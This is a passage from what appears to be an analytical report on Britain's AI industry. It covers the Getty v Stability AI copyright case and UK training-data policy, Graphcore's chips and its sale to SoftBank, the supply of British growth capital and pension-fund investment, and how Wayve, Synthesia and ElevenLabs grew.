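Smith agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so a downloaded file could count as one. But she found that the model was not an infringing copy, because an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work. The model's weights are numbers that training adjusts, and the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works (quoted in Sidley, 2025). Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because early versions of the model sometimes produced pictures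 with something like Getty's watermark.

The decision lets a company train a model abroad and then distribute it in Britain, provided the model does not contain copies of the works it was trained on. This matters most for open-weight models, because a customer of a closed model receives only its answers. The weights stay on the developer's server, so it is harder to argue that anyone has imported them.

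Getty's appeal could change this. In December 2025, in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to challenge her reading of "infringing copy", a point no court had considered for an AI model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the hearing, which the Court of Appeal scheduled for 2026. The appeal cannot settle whether a company may train on copyrighted works in Britain, because Getty abandoned its training claim. Smith dismissed the claim but ordered the record to state that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest she had ruled on it.

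### The government's change of mind

British ministers have twice proposed relaxing the law on training data, and backed down both times. In June 2022 the government announced an exception for data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out, but dropped it the following February after protests from the creative industries.

A new government opened a consultation in December 2024 on four options: leaving the law unchanged, strengthening copyright, a broad exception, and an exception with an opt-out. It preferred the last, which resembled the European rule. Newspapers, publishers and the music industry campaigned against this plan under the name "Make it Fair". More than 11,500 people and organisations responded to the consultation, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Of those who used the government's online questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases and 3% supported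 the opt-out. People chose whether to respond, so the figures reflect how well each side mobilised rather than what the public thinks.

In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), the government said it no longer preferred the opt-out. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, calls the report "a pause and reset" because ministers will not reform the law until they are confident of the effects. Mills & Reeve says the opt-out remains possible. Meanwhile, the 2014 law still applies, and a company that trains models commercially in Britain without licences takes a legal risk. According to the government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment*, the economic effect of the existing rules is uncertain, but they could limit growth.

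### Does copyright law keep developers away?

Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister, thinks copyright restrictions deter developers from training models in Britain. Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs until 2025 and now sits on the board of Nscale, a British data-centre company. In 2026 he told City AM, a London business newspaper, that nobody sensible would train a large language model in Britain and that nobody does. *UK is of 'marginal relevance'* quotes him as saying that if a government sides with rights holders, "you're never going to attract foundation model LLM developers". He also blamed the price of energy. A year earlier, according to Digital Watch's *Clegg says artist permission rule could harm UK AI sector*, he had said that requiring artists' permission in Britain alone could "kill the AI industry in this country overnight".

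Part of the claim is plausible. A company that copies much of the web onto servers in Essex takes a legal risk that it could avoid by renting servers in Virginia, so it would choose Virginia if everything else were equal.

But companies can easily avoid the risk by training abroad, so copyright law cannot explain why Britain has so few developers of its own. Stability was an English company that trained abroad, and it defeated the main copyright claims in an English court. The law affects where a company puts its computers much more than where it has its headquarters, who owns it or where its researchers live. Google DeepMind, for example, can employ people in London to work on a model trained in another country.

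The timing does not fit Clegg's account well either. The government favoured a wide exception for part of 2022 and an opt-out from December 2024 to March 2026, so it leaned towards developers for much of the AI boom. Investors may still have worried about the existing law, but no minister had decided to side with rights holders when Google bought DeepMind or when OpenAI and Anthropic took the lead.

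Countries with more permissive laws have not done noticeably better than Britain, so such a law may help but is not enough. Since 2019, Japan has allowed copying for data analysis, including for commercial purposes, unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner. Germany has had the European opt-out rule since 2021. Stanford HAI's count of notable models for 2025 includes none from either country, and one each from Britain and France. France's leading developer, Mistral, works under the same European rule as German companies.

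There is little direct evidence that companies have chosen a training location for legal reasons. Proskauer, a law firm, writes that developers and investors are in some cases already taking legal uncertainty into account when they decide where to deploy and invest. This is a general observation by lawyers who advise such clients, without the details of a particular decision that would make it more persuasive. Stability's choice is not a clear example, because most large clusters for rent were abroad anyway. The lack of evidence is not conclusive, because a developer that moved its training to escape British copyright law would have good reason not to admit it while rights holders were looking for someone to sue.

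The law could matter more for companies that want to use British computers. When Clegg spoke to City AM, the government had just launched its £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which offers start-ups access to national supercomputers. A start-up that uses these to train a commercial model on unlicensed text would be copying the text in Britain, so Stability's defence would not help it. Clegg's company, Nscale, would benefit if the law changed, because its customers would face the same problem.

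Rights holders reply that developers can pay for what they use. They want an opt-in system, in which a developer must get a licence before training and disclose what it used. In 2023 Getty launched its own image generator with Nvidia, trained only on pictures that Getty had the right to use. More than 50,000 photographers and other contributors have given Getty exclusive licences, so a developer can negotiate with one company instead of each contributor. Universal and Warner agreed partnerships with Stability on music tools before they bought shares in it.

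They also object that an opt-out puts the work on the wrong people. A photographer can mark a personal website as closed to data mining, but copies of a picture on other sites may not be marked. Without disclosure rules, the photographer may never learn that a developer used the picture. Few photographers could afford a case like Getty's. Getty said after the 2025 ruling that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single company, and it called for stronger transparency rules, as Tobitt (2025) reported.

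Some rights holders want Britain to block models that break its rules, even if they were trained abroad. Onward, a think tank that favours wider freedom to train, argues in *Permission to learn* that this would conflict with the territorial basis of copyright in the Berne Convention, the main international treaty on the subject. Such a rule would remove the advantage of training in Virginia, but British application firms could lose access to the models they build on.

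Licences would still be expensive for a new developer. The parts of LAION's list used for Stable Diffusion contain about 3 billion pictures, so licences at one cent each would have cost $30 million, fifty times what Mostaque said the original training run cost. Large developers can afford such sums. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a case over pirated books, days after announcing $13 billion of new investment.

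## Graphcore: a British AI chip maker sold abroad, and the supply of growth capital

Graphcore, a Bristol company that Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles founded in 2016, designed a processor to replace Nvidia chips like the ones Stability AI rented to train its models. In July 2024 SoftBank, the Japanese owner of Arm, bought Graphcore for less than investors had put into it. Graphcore had raised almost $700 million, and its accounts suggest that it ran short of customers before it ran short of capital.

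### A processor with its memory inside

Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) contain thousands of small arithmetic units. Groups of these units carry out the same instruction on different numbers at once, which suits the large tables of numbers in a neural network. Most of the network is stored in separate memory chips beside the processor, and for some work the GPU spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

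Graphcore's processor, which it called an intelligence processing unit (IPU), had its memory on the chip itself. The second version, from 2020, had 900 megabytes of memory divided among 1,472 cores. Each core could run a different program, so the IPU suited models whose parts have to do different things. Techzine's *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore* mentions claims that the IPU ran some AI workloads up to 16 times faster.

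But 900 megabytes is very little for a language model. At two bytes per parameter, one IPU could hold

900 million ÷ 2 = 450 million parameters

OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. Storing them would have taken 389 IPUs, but only nine of Nvidia's A100 chips, which had 40 gigabytes of memory each. Training takes several times more memory on either chip. Graphcore's servers had extra memory for larger models, but it was slower, so using it sacrificed part of the IPU's advantage. Former employees told Sifted, a publication about European start-ups, that the company had made poor commercial and technical decisions while the AI market moved in a direction that did not suit it.

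### Why customers stayed with Nvidia

Nvidia released CUDA, its software for programming GPUs to do general calculations, in 2007. When Graphcore's first chip came out about ten years later, researchers had already written most of the common AI software for Nvidia's chips. Graphcore wrote its own software, Poplar, and made it work with PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, so standard models could run on its chips. But customers with unusual code had to adapt and test it, and they had fewer people to ask for help than Nvidia's customers did.

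A customer gains from switching if

s × H > K

where H is its spending on hardware, s is the fraction it would save, and K is the cost of moving its software and retraining its staff. A company that spends $5 million on chips and could save 20% gains $1 million, which pays for a handful of engineers for a year. Switching therefore made most sense for the largest buyers, but Google and Amazon were designing their own chips. Microsoft invested in Graphcore in 2018 and began offering IPUs through its cloud in 2019. The Times reported in 2022 that Microsoft had dropped the arrangement, and a year later Microsoft announced its own AI chip.

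Nvidia also kept improving its products. It spent $7.3 billion on research and development in the financial year to January 2023, more than ten times the total Graphcore raised as an independent company. Sutton's argument about rising fixed costs applies here too, because a challenger with a faster chip soon has to beat Nvidia's next one.

### Money or customers?

Investors were generous to Graphcore at first. It raised over $300 million in its first three years, according to UKTN (2024), a British technology news site. In December 2020 it raised another $222 million at a valuation of $2.77 billion, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan led that round.

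Yet revenue was only about $5 million in 2021, when Graphcore still had plenty of cash, and $2.7 million in 2022, when it lost $205 million. In 2022 it spent about $77 for each dollar of sales, while Stability planned to spend $14. At that rate, the money from the 2020 round would have lasted thirteen months. *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore* (insideHPC, 2024) quotes a Reuters report that Graphcore cut its workforce by a fifth to 494, closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea, and disclosed that it needed more cash to break even.

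Cerebras, a Californian company that also keeps memory on the processor, had raised about as much as Graphcore by the end of 2021. Its revenue was $25 million in 2022 and $79 million in 2023, and G42 of Abu Dhabi provided 83% of the 2023 total. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras. This suggests that Graphcore needed a large customer like G42 more than another funding round, although the comparison is imperfect because Cerebras's much larger chip coped better with big models.

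The two shortages also made each other worse. A data centre uses its chips for years and depends on the maker to update the software, so a supplier that may run out of cash is a risky choice. Toon told reporters that capital had become "more challenging" to find over the previous two years, and that SoftBank could help Graphcore reach large customers. The British state hadn't helped much as a buyer. Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer in Graphcore's home city, uses Nvidia chips.

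### The sale to SoftBank

Graphcore had been looking for a buyer since February 2024, at a price that could exceed £400 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *SoftBank acquires British AI chip designer Graphcore*. Neither company disclosed the final price. AnandTech's *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* (2024) cites reports of $400 million and $500 million, and Computing's *SoftBank acquires British AI chipmaker Graphcore* gives the Financial Times's figure of about $600 million. Even the highest figure is 78% below Graphcore's 2020 valuation.

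Graphcore became a wholly owned subsidiary of SoftBank Group but kept its name and its Bristol headquarters, according to *UK AI Chip Designer Graphcore Acquired by SoftBank Group* (2024), by Graphcore's law firm, Orrick. The government approved the sale after a national security review.

Some employees' shares became worthless because the price was too low to repay everything that investors had put in. Venture investors usually hold preference shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders get anything. Molten Ventures, a London fund that first invested in 2016, got back $26 million (Wise, 2024, *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*).

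Graphcore was hiring again within months. In October 2025 it announced plans to invest up to £1 billion in India over ten years, starting with 500 jobs in Bengaluru. The company is probably stronger than it would have been alone, but its owner in Tokyo now has the final say on where it grows.

### Who pays for growth

Wider evidence does show a shortage of British growth capital, though the total amount of money is not the main problem. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Statistics* (2026) break down the equity that private technology companies raised in 2025:

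| Stage of company | Raised (£m) | Deals | Average deal (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (developing a product) | 590 | 322 | 1.8 |
| Venture (expanding the team and technology) | 3,400 | 653 | 5.2 |
| Growth (significant revenue or market presence) | 3,400 | 222 | 15.4 |
| Established | 823 | 87 | 9.5 |

Growth-stage companies raised as much as venture-stage ones, in a third as many deals. But British investors rarely fund large deals alone. Deals with only British investors averaged £2.4 million, compared with £28.7 million for deals with only foreign investors. The government could not classify the investors in 57% of deals, though these accounted for only a fifth of the money.

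Foreign investors' participation in UK venture capital is much higher in large deals than in small ones. *Venture Capital in the UK* (2026), a report from the industry's trade body, UK Private Capital, finds that in 2025 deals with at least one foreign investor made up 4% of the money raised in deals below £1 million and 85% of the money raised in deals above £50 million. These figures count the full value of a deal even if the foreign investor did not lead it and supplied only a small part of the money.

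The data company Dealroom avoided this problem in a study for the government by dividing each funding round equally among its investors. Rothschild & Co's *Growth Equity Update* (2026) reports that, by that method, 74% of British venture capital came from abroad in 2025, the highest share in ten years. Rothschild & Co thinks the true share is probably higher, since equal division understates the contributions of the largest investors in each round.

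### Pension funds

In February 2025 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in *UK risks becoming an ‘incubator economy’ if we don’t take action* (2025) about British technology companies moving abroad or selling to foreign buyers. In November the Lords Science and Technology Committee put much of the blame on pension funds in *Bleeding to death* (2025). It reported that these funds supplied 72% of venture capital in the United States but only 10% in Britain, although the figures come from a 2022 publication.

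British pension funds held more than half of their assets in British shares in 2000 and hold less than 5% now. Sir John Bell, then president of the Ellison Institute of Technology in Oxford, told the Science and Technology Committee that a change in accounting caused the fall. Older schemes, which promise a pension linked to salary, moved into safe government bonds once employers had to show these promises on their balance sheets. The committee also found that British funds had concentrated on low fees and that many were too small to employ venture capital specialists. The pension scheme for local government workers has £392 billion, split among 87 funds.

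Private companies make up a small part of these portfolios. In September 2024 the newer type of scheme held 2% of its assets in unlisted British companies, private-sector salary-linked schemes held 5%, and local government schemes held 10%. Venture capital makes up 0.007% of the assets of British and Irish pension funds.

Eleven large pension providers promised in 2023 to put 5% of their default funds, which hold the savings of members who make no choice of their own, into unlisted companies by 2030. By February 2025 they had reached 0.6%, £11 billion short of the target. A second agreement, in 2025, set a target of 10% for private assets, half of it in Britain, but property and infrastructure also count towards it. Three pension funds committed £3 billion that October but earmarked only £100 million for British companies. UK Private Capital surveyed 83 investment firms in spring 2026 and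 could identify only two binding commitments from default funds to venture capital funds. The group's members have an interest in complaining because they would manage the money, but two is very few after almost three years.

UK Private Capital argues that savers are missing out. British venture funds returned 13.3% a year over the ten years to 2024, compared with 6.2% for the London stock market. Those returns depend partly on estimated values for companies the funds have not yet sold, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as Graphcore's was. Ontario Teachers', with assets of about C$256 billion, can absorb a bad investment of that size more easily than a small British scheme could.

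The government can now legally compel providers to meet their targets, subject to conditions. Andy Haldane, an economic adviser to the prime minister, instead wants tax relief to favour savings invested in British companies. Sir John Kingman, chair of the pension and investment company Legal & General, opposed compulsion in evidence to the Lords. But neither policy would do much for a frontier developer. Even if the eleven providers invested the missing £11 billion, that would be less than OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025, and they would spread it across many companies and several years.

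### Where companies list and who buys them

Venture funds must repay their investors, usually within about ten years, so they need to sell their shares in companies to a buyer or on a stock market. Louis Taylor, head of the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, told the Science and Technology Committee that companies tend to move towards the source of their capital. In the first eight months of 2025, seven British companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, compared with 129 listings in the United States.

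A New York listing is not always the better choice. Marcus Stuttard of the London Stock Exchange Group told the committee that, of 20 British companies that had listed there in the previous decade and raised over £100 million each, only three were trading above their initial price. His employer competes with the New York exchanges, but Raspberry Pi, the Cambridge computer maker, also decided that it would do no worse in London.

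Several British technology companies have gone to foreign buyers:

| Company | Business | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm (2016) | Processor designs | SoftBank, Japan | $32 billion |
| Imagination Technologies (2017) | Graphics chip designs | Canyon Bridge, backed by the Chinese state | £550 million |
| Graphcore (2024) | AI chips | SoftBank, Japan | $400–600 million (press reports) |
| Darktrace (2024) | Cybersecurity | Thoma Bravo, United States | $5.3 billion |
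| Oxford Ionics (2025) | Quantum computing | IonQ, United States | about $1 billion |

A shortage of growth capital explains only some of these sales. Arm was a profitable company on the London stock market, and its shareholders accepted an offer from SoftBank 43% above the market price. SoftBank listed Arm in New York in 2023, and its value later passed $100 billion, so British shareholders missed most of the gain. Apple, the source of about half of Imagination's revenue, announced in 2017 that it would stop using Imagination's designs. Darktrace was also listed in London, and its former chief executive, Baroness Gustafsson, told the committee that a listed company has to put a takeover offer like the one it received to its shareholders. The shortage of capital best explains the sale of Oxford Ionics, a young company with venture investors and large future costs.

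### Is the gap closing?

Start-ups have raised much more money since the Lords reported. Those of all kinds raised $17 billion in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to HSBC Innovation Banking and Dealroom's *UK H1 2026 Innovation Update* (2026). The record $11 billion that Tech Nation reported for AI companies covers the same half-year.

A few companies received much of this funding. Wayve's $1.2 billion round in February and Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1 billion round together made up about a fifth of Tech Nation's total. AI companies raised 19 of the half-year's 28 "megarounds", usually defined as rounds of at least $100 million, according to UKTN's *Record AI investment drives strongest UK startup funding since 2022* (2026).

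The British Business Bank's *Small Business Equity Tracker 2026* shows the same concentration in different data. Three deals supplied about £3 billion of the £4.6 billion that British companies raised in the first quarter of 2026. The total was 28% higher than a year earlier, but investment in smaller businesses fell by 43%. In 2025, growth-stage investment in smaller businesses had risen by 10% to £5.7 billion, while the number of seed deals fell by 27%.

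A record total is therefore compatible with the complaints in the UK government's sector study, in which 53% of the AI firms surveyed said that access to equity had significantly affected their ability to meet their goals. Dedicated AI firms raised £2.9 billion in 2024, in deals averaging £5.9 million. That is about 490 deals for some 3,300 firms, so most firms raised nothing that year. Some did not need to, and investors may have had good reasons to refuse others, so we can't infer from the 53% how many good companies went unfunded. The survey also predates the boom of 2026.

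Britain has recently fallen further behind the United States in venture capital investment as a share of GDP. According to the British Business Bank, this share averaged 0.60% in Britain and 0.79% in the United States in 2023–25, making the American figure 32% higher. In 2022–24 it was 7% higher. Both averages include 2023 and 2024, so nearly all of the change comes from replacing 2022 with 2025, when a few American AI companies raised enormous sums.

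Measuring the gap relative to GDP also understates the disadvantage of a British frontier developer, whose fixed costs are no lower in a smaller economy. Closing the gap completely would bring in about £6 billion a year for all start-ups combined, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone has raised.

The best British companies can now raise $1 billion, which DeepMind could hardly have done in 2014, but most of the money comes from abroad. The shortage of British growth capital therefore explains who owns successful British companies better than it explains why so few of them train frontier models.

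### The state returns to chips

In June 2026 the government announced an AI Hardware Plan worth £1.1 billion. Koopman (2026) reported in *Labour bets £1.1bn on Britain's AI chip race* that the largest item is £750 million for a national supercomputer, due by 2030. This sum includes £400 million for advanced chips. The government committed £150 million of that £400 million to inference chips that summer.

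The government hopes that ordering chips early will help British designers get started. Graphcore lacked this kind of help. The £150 million is about seventy times Graphcore's 2022 revenue. If British designers win the orders, the money could give a new company income and a working installation to show other buyers. But it can't replace commercial customers. Nvidia's revenue averaged more than £150 million a day in its 2026 financial year.

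The state is also buying shares. On 11 November 2026 its Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a chip company based in London and Bristol. The round valued the company at over £5 billion, more than twice Graphcore's peak. Fractile is developing chips that run trained models faster and with less energy. Its design places memory and calculation close together, as Graphcore's did. Demand for such designs has grown as developers spend more on inference, the running of trained models. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license the technology of Groq, an American company whose inference chips keep the model in memory on the processor.

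The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) justifies the investment in Fractile as a way to reduce reliance on overseas technology and keep jobs and profits in Britain. The three private investors it names are all American: Lightspeed, Redpoint and CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company. The British Business Bank can invest up to £60 million directly in a growth company. At a £5 billion valuation, that would buy 1.2% of Fractile, far too little to prevent a sale. Ministers could still block a foreign takeover on national security grounds, but they had the same power when SoftBank bought Graphcore.

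## Wayve, Synthesia and ElevenLabs: how British application firms grew

Graphcore competed with Nvidia in a broad market and found few buyers. Three London start-ups chose narrower markets: Wayve develops self-driving software, Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and ElevenLabs generates speech. Each trains its own models, but only for one kind of task, so they are application firms. Synthesia and ElevenLabs already have large revenue, and investors have put $2.8 billion into Wayve.

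### What the three firms sell and how they grew

| | Wayve | Synthesia | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2017 | 2017 | 2022 |
| Models it trains | Driving, simulated video | Talking avatars | Speech, transcription, music |
| What it rents | Cloud computing | Some voices and video clips | Language models |
| Raised before large revenue | $2.8 billion so far | About $157 million | About $101 million |
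| Latest revenue | Still small | $113 million in 2025 | $700 million a year (November 2026 rate) |
| Latest valuation | $8.6 billion | $4 billion | $22 billion |
| Main legal company | English | English | American |

Alex Kendall, a New Zealander, finished a doctorate in deep learning at Cambridge in 2017 and co-founded Wayve the same year. Older self-driving systems combine AI with detailed maps and hand-written rules. Wayve trains a model that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions, so the company can enter a new city without mapping it first. According to IT之家's *伦敦自动驾驶公司Wayve成海外资本新宠儿* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software works with many kinds of sensors and chips, which lets Wayve license it to almost any carmaker.

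Wayve has raised $2.8 billion in total (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). SoftBank led a round of just over $1 billion in 2024, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan are also investors. Wayve will earn large licence fees only if carmakers sell cars with its software, which they have barely begun to do. Mercedes-Benz agreed in September 2026 to install it within two years (Lambert, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*, 2026). Nissan plans to use it in a Japanese minivan by its 2028 financial year but is still assessing its safety (中财网, *Wayve获28亿美元融资 AI自动驾驶获车企青睐*, 2026). Uber began offering rides in Wayve's cars in London in September 2026, with drivers still on board (Lewis, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, 2026).

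A Synthesia customer types a script and picks an avatar to read it aloud, often for a staff training video. Lourdes Agapito of University College London and Matthias Niessner of the Technical University of Munich founded the company with two Danish entrepreneurs. Its newest avatars run on its own model, Express-3, according to Synthesia's *Interactive Avatar API*. The company also uses speech technology from ElevenLabs (Sklar, 2025, *ElevenLabs scales UK and US presence*) and offers clips from Google's video model, Veo.

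Synthesia had raised about $157 million by the end of 2023. Its revenue was $58.3 million in 2024 and $113.2 million in 2025, while its pre-tax loss grew from $59.2 million to $69.9 million, according to Telecompaper's *Synthesia revenue grows 94% to USD 113.2 million in 2025*. It therefore spent about $1.62 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, down from $2.02 a year earlier. GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company, led its $200 million funding round in January 2026. The other main investors, including Accel, Kleiner Perkins and Nvidia, are American too.

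The idea for ElevenLabs came from Polish television, where one flat voice reads every part in a foreign film. Its founders, Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski, met at school in Warsaw and released their first convincing speech model in early 2023. The company took about 20 months to reach $100 million of annual recurring revenue (annualised revenue from regular sales). The second $100 million took ten months and the third took five (Dina, 2026, *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*).

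ElevenLabs had raised about $101 million by the time it reached the first milestone. Its first round raised $2 million at a valuation of $9 million. By November 2026 its recurring revenue had reached $700 million. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* that the company hoped to start a new round in early 2027. The $22 billion valuation comes from a sale of employees' shares in September, which brought the company no new money. ElevenLabs (2026) names the American investment managers Wellington and T. Rowe Price as the lead buyers. Ontario Teachers', which had led Graphcore's 2020 round, also bought shares.

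### Why narrow models need less computing power

Staniszewski told Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, that leading voice models have between a few billion and tens of billions of parameters. Suppose a developer trains one with 10 billion parameters on a million hours of speech and divides each second into 50 tokens. The amount of training data is

1,000,000 × 3,600 × 50 = 1.8 × 10^11 tokens

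and the usual approximation for training compute gives

6 × 10^10 × 1.8 × 10^11 ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP

This is about 300 times less than DeepSeek needed for V3, which was itself a cheap model for its ability.

In 2023, Wayve researchers described GAIA-1, a model that generates realistic driving video for training and testing. Its three parts had just over 9 billion parameters combined and took about 38,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips to train. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $75,000. By comparison, DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million hours on faster chips. Wayve's later models are larger, and GAIA-1 did not drive the car, but training one finished model was clearly a small part of the company's spending.

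A narrow model can be small because it needs to know much less. A speech model has to recognise sarcasm in a sentence about contract law, but it doesn't have to know any contract law. When ElevenLabs' customers need that knowledge, for a telephone agent say, a language model from another company supplies it. The agent works in three steps:

1. ElevenLabs' transcription model turns the caller's speech into text.
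2. A rented language model writes the reply.
3. ElevenLabs' speech model reads the reply aloud.

These models also have to be small so that they can respond quickly. Callers notice a one-second delay, and a car has to react faster than that using its onboard chips. A much larger model would be too slow on the same hardware, even if it gave better answers.

In Sutton's theory, companies keep spending more because customers can see the improvement. This spending race drives up fixed costs at the frontier. Staniszewski thinks models for audiobook narration have probably reached a size beyond which larger ones hardly sound better, although some other uses will still benefit from larger models. Where quality levels off like this, the race weakens, and a small company can catch up with a rich one and stay level.

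For speech models, good data and people who understand it matter more than computing power. Most recordings lack an accurate transcript, and almost none have notes on the speaker's emotions, so ElevenLabs hired labellers and had voice coaches train them. In *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*, a 2025 interview by Sequoia Capital, an ElevenLabs investor, Staniszewski estimated that there were only 50 to 100 great audio researchers in the world. ElevenLabs employed about 15 researchers and research engineers at the time. That was enough to compete with companies hundreds of times richer, because those companies had concentrated on text and images.

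How quickly a firm reaches paying customers depends more on the harm its mistakes can do than on the cost of training its models. An author who was an early ElevenLabs user pasted an entire book into a text box meant for a few lines, published the recording as an audiobook and got good reviews. If a sentence sounded wrong, the author could generate it again. A driving model's mistake can kill someone, so Wayve needs years of testing, permission from regulators, and carmakers that plan new vehicles years ahead. This is why Wayve, despite its small models, has raised almost 28 times as much as ElevenLabs had raised when its recurring revenue reached $100 million.

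Success in a narrow market does not give a company enough money to develop frontier models. ElevenLabs' revenue of $700 million is about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. OpenAI's spending on research and development in 2025 was 27 times ElevenLabs' revenue.

### How British is ElevenLabs?

ElevenLabs started in London, where Eleven Labs Ltd was incorporated on 4 January 2022 (Companies House's *Company Overview for ELEVEN LABS LTD (13826669)*). When it opened its London office, the company called the city its largest employee hub. In September 2025 it had 68 employees in Britain and 61 in the United States. But it hires people wherever they live, and by 2026 it had 470 staff in total.

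The legal documents suggest that the parent company of ElevenLabs is American. Under the 2024 terms of service, British customers contracted with Eleven Labs Inc., at an address in New York. The same company applied for the British trade mark in 2025, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2025/032* (2025), and is still named in the October 2026 terms for customers outside Europe. These documents do not prove that the American company owns the British one, but investors normally buy shares in the company that holds the contracts and the brand. Sacra's *ElevenLabs* gives New York as the headquarters.

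Most of the well-known investors are also American, so ElevenLabs is mostly American-owned, though much of the company is in Britain. American export rules would apply directly to Eleven Labs Inc., wherever its researchers work. The founders seem relaxed about the company's nationality, and Staniszewski told Sequoia that they had never thought of it as specifically Polish, British or American.

Synthesia and Wayve have a stronger legal claim to be British. Synthesia files accounts for its whole group at Companies House, and Wayve's main company, Wayve Technologies Ltd, is also English. Like most British companies that raise large rounds, both are still largely foreign-owned. In 2025 The Information reported that the American software company Adobe had discussed buying Synthesia for about $3 billion but had not agreed a price.

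### What Britain offers these companies

British universities contributed to all three companies. Kendall of Wayve earned his doctorate at Cambridge, and Agapito of Synthesia did her research at University College London. At ElevenLabs, Staniszewski had studied at Imperial College and Dabkowski at Oxford and Cambridge. All four came from abroad, so universities that attract talented foreign students and researchers can help Britain gain new companies if those people stay.

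Tax relief makes early investment much less risky. Under the Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme, someone who puts £100,000 into a very young company can take £50,000 off their income tax. If the company fails, an investor who pays tax at 45% can claim relief on the other £50,000 as well. The most they can lose is

£100,000 − £50,000 − (0.45 × £50,000) = £27,500

Investors who buy shares through the Seed Enterprise Investment Scheme and hold them for three years pay no capital gains tax on their profit. A company can raise only £250,000 through this scheme, but the larger Enterprise Investment Scheme lets investors deduct 30% of what they invest from their income tax bill. Since April 2026, a research-intensive company can raise up to £40 million over its lifetime through such schemes.

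The government also pays part of the research bill. A small or medium-sized company that makes a loss and spends at least 30% of its costs on research can deduct £186 from its taxable income for every £100 of qualifying research. It can then exchange the resulting loss for cash at 14.5%:

£186 × 0.145 ≈ £27

Since 2023, companies have been able to claim R&D tax relief on data licences and cloud computing, so the state can cover over a quarter of a start-up's bill for training a model.

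These schemes suit application firms because the sums are about the right size. ElevenLabs' first two rounds, for example, came to $21 million. The limits are far too low for a frontier developer, since £40 million is about what OpenAI spent on research and development every day in 2025. Tax relief for small companies helps businesses that can start small, although British policy did not set out to favour applications over general-purpose models.

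Large British customers are nearby too. Revolut, the London financial company, began using ElevenLabs' agents for customer support in January 2026, and the Cardiff insurer Admiral uses them for telephone calls. Synthesia's *Introducing Syren* lists financial services, healthcare and professional services among its target industries. Employers in these industries have large workforces that need regular training as rules change. The online grocer Ocado invested £10 million in Wayve in 2021 and let it collect data from delivery vans.

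But British customers were probably helpful but not essential. ElevenLabs also sells to Stripe, Deutsche Telekom and the governments of Ukraine and Greece. The carmakers that have announced plans with Wayve are all foreign, because Britain no longer has a large carmaker of its own. A start-up in Paris or Berlin could sell to most of the same companies.

Staniszewski told Sequoia that the main advantage of building ElevenLabs in Europe had been its talented, hard-working staff. The main disadvantage, he said, was a shortage of people who had already built and sold large companies and could advise on the next steps. If he is right, each successful company makes the next one a little easier to build, provided its founders and early employees stay.

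### What a study of British AI firms found

Ashraf and colleagues looked for such patterns across the whole sector. They started with a public list of 3,280 AI organisations, added others that the research company glass.ai found on the web, and checked them against company records and LinkedIn. This gave them 4,392 companies and universities from 2000 to 2024. Of those still active at the end of 2024, 41.3% were in London.

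The researchers also tried to predict a company's revenue from its size, age, industry, technical specialities and neighbourhood. They took neighbourhood details, such as population density and residents' qualifications, from census data. To measure specialisation, they scored the AI terms on each company's website, giving more weight to terms that few other companies used.

Their model, CatBoost, builds hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree sorts companies by a series of questions, such as whether a company has more than 50 employees, and each new tree corrects errors made by the previous ones. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the companies and tested it on the rest. They then used a second method, SHAP, to divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much including each one changed the prediction.

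On the test companies, the model explained 55% of the variation in the logarithm of revenue. The typical error was 2.00 on that scale, so if the researchers used natural logarithms, a typical prediction was too high or too low by a factor of about seven (e² ≈ 7.4). Company size accounted for 75% of the model's explanatory power. For revenue per employee, the website score accounted for 84% of the explanatory power.

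These results show association, not cause. Having more staff can increase a company's sales, but higher sales also let it afford more staff. A successful company may have a richer website because it has more products to describe. Prosperous neighbourhoods may help companies grow, or growing companies may move to them. SHAP cannot separate these possibilities because it explains the model's predictions, not what would happen if a company moved to London or rewrote its website.

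Small British companies do not have to publish their revenue, so only 451 companies, about a tenth of the total, had complete enough data for the model. These companies are probably larger and older than the rest. A company's registered address also does not always show where its staff work. Eleven Labs Ltd gave an address in central London, but its staff worked in many countries.

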